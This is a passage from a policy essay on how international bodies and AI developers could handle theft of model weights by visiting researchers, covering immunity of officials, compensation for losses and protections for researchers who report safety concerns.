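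An ideological leaker might believe that the public has a right to the weights, or that a company is concealing a danger. Longer sentences won't stop someone who has already accepted prison. Daniel Ellsberg expected to spend the rest of his life there when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, though a judge dismissed the charges in 1973 because of government misconduct. A leaker who wants to expose a danger may have no reason to leak if she can report it to a trusted official who will act. If she wants everyone to have the model, only the site's physical controls are likely to stop her.

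An agent who leaves the country may never face a court. Abdul Qadeer Khan had been back in Pakistan for years when a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence, in 1983, to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons. American trade-secret law reaches acts abroad if any step in the crime took place in the United States, but the suspect's government may refuse to extradite him. American authorities can still seize his American assets, arrest him if he travels to a country that would extradite him, and sanction companies that use what he took. These measures don't recover the weights, and once an agent has fled, penalties are mainly useful against accomplices who stayed behind.

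### When the offender is an international official

Staff of an international body usually have functional immunity, which protects them from legal proceedings in national courts over their official work. Without it, a government could prosecute an inspector for an unwelcome report. But a developer would want to know whether a researcher could steal its model and then claim immunity.

Courts have rejected claims of immunity for official duties from UN employees accused of spying. In 1949 the FBI arrested Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet engineer working for the United Nations, as he met an American who was passing him secrets. A court held that espionage was no part of his UN duties and sentenced him to fifteen years, but suspended the sentence on condition that he leave the country. In 1978 a court convicted two Soviet employees of the UN and sentenced them to fifty years each. The following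 year the United States exchanged them for five Soviet dissidents.

Functional immunity is a greater obstacle to prosecution when a breach is closely tied to the person's official work, such as a report that reveals more than it should. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that national courts should presume the UN Secretary-General is correct when he finds that someone acted officially, unless they have the most compelling reasons to disagree. An AI body's director would therefore have great influence over whether a member of staff could be tried.

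The OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, has the clearest published procedure. Its inspectors are a close parallel to researchers inside an AI company because they see the commercial secrets of private chemical plants. All staff sign a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out what follows a breach.

1. The director-general must promptly open an investigation if there is sufficient indication of a breach, or if a member state alleges one. Member states are supposed to help as far as they can.
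2. If he finds that a staff member broke the rules, he must impose disciplinary measures.
3. If the breach is serious, he may waive her immunity from national courts. He does not have to.
4. A state with jurisdiction can then prosecute her, if it has a suitable law and can get hold of her.
5. If the breach involves both a member state and the organisation, the dispute goes to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel of twenty people whom the member states appoint.

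The third step matters more at this organisation than at many others because its inspectors have nearly the same immunity as diplomats while on a mission. That immunity covers private acts as well as official ones, so a court could not try an inspector without a waiver, even for an obvious theft. The commission appears never to have settled a dispute, either because breaches have been rare and minor or because states have preferred to deal with them privately.

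The IAEA also forbids its staff to reveal industrial secrets. Under the Additional Protocol, it must maintain a procedure for handling breaches, which its board approves and reviews. Under its agreement on immunities, the agency has both the right and the duty to waive immunity where it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. The agency has no equivalent of the Confidentiality Commission, so a state with a complaint must go through the agency's management and board or use the arbitration clause in its safeguards agreement.

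An AI body could adopt the chemical weapons procedure but make waiver of immunity compulsory for the deliberate theft of weights. The director would still decide whether a theft had taken place, and so could protect a colleague or surrender one under pressure from a powerful member. To prevent this, an independent panel could make that decision instead.

### Who pays for a lost model

The annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention states that the organisation that implements the convention is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. The IAEA's model agreement, by contrast, provides for the settlement of claims for damage under international law. But only states can bring claims under either system, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to persuade its government to act for it, and might wait years.

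The thief is unlikely to be able to pay for the developer's loss. Ding's restitution of $190,000 is about 0.25 per cent of the $78 million that the computing time for GPT-4 reportedly cost. The comparison is rough, because he took documents rather than a model, but few individuals could repay even a small fraction of the cost of training. If an international body's immunity also protected it from lawsuits, the developer would bear almost the whole loss and so have a strong reason to refuse entry.

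The body's member states could guarantee compensation. If twenty states agreed to share a loss of $200 million equally, each would risk $10 million. If the chance of a theft were 1% a year, the expected annual cost would be $2 million, or $100,000 for each state. An insurer might take on some of the risk for a premium above its expected cost. A contract could send disputes to arbitration, so that the developer would not need to overcome the body's immunity in court. The states would probably insist on paying less if the developer's security had been poor.

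Some of the loss would still go uncompensated. The computing bill is only a minimum estimate of what a model is worth to its owner, and no fund of this kind would compensate the public for cyberattacks carried out with a stolen model. Compensation might also make a developer careless about visitors, so the guarantee should leave the developer with part of the risk.

### Penalties that silence researchers

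A developer can use penalties for leaks to punish criticism. In 1996 Nancy Olivieri, a Canadian doctor, concluded that a drug she was testing might be harming patients. The manufacturer, Apotex, ended the trials and threatened to sue her under a confidentiality agreement if she told the patients. An inquiry for Canada's association of university teachers later supported her. OpenAI put similar pressure on departing employees. Until press reports in May 2024, its exit agreements allowed it to cancel their equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. It then released former employees from the promise.

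A visiting researcher at a secure site would be even easier to silence, because the developer could suspend her instead of suing her. One of the ten grounds in the ONS draft is bringing the accreditation scheme into disrepute, and a developer with a similarly vague rule might use it as a pretext to suspend a researcher who criticised the site in public.

The usual remedies are written reasons, an appeal and protected reporting. Written reasons force the host to identify the rule and the evidence, and let others compare cases. The ONS draft sends appeals to the UK Statistics Authority, the same body that withdraws accreditation. Our Future Health uses an independent reviewer, which is a better model for AI because the host has more at stake in the findings. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or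 suspend researchers who test their models in good faith, and that independent reviewers help decide who qualifies. The proposal mainly concerns people testing models through ordinary accounts, but the principle also applies on site.

A developer should be able to suspend a researcher immediately if it suspects her of stealing model weights, because waiting for an appeal would leave her with access to them. An independent panel could then have, say, five working days to confirm or reverse the suspension. The researcher could also deposit her findings with the panel every week, under the same security rules, so that a suspension wouldn't suppress her results. A developer that knew the panel already had unfavorable findings would gain less by removing her.

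Existing legal protection for reporting is patchy. American trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But a developer whose model hides dangerous abilities may not have broken any law. The official must also be American, so a researcher who took her concerns to an international body would not have immunity. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some employees of large AI developers who report serious risks, but a visiting researcher employed by a university is not the developer's employee.

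A rule for secure sites could fill these gaps by naming a cleared official or panel to whom any visitor may report a safety concern, whether or not it involves a crime, and by barring the developer from penalising visitors who do so. Dishonest visitors could do little to abuse the rule, because someone reporting that a model deceives its testers needs to share test results and a few examples, but almost never the weights. The rule would not protect a visitor who sent the weights to a newspaper, even if she were right about the danger.
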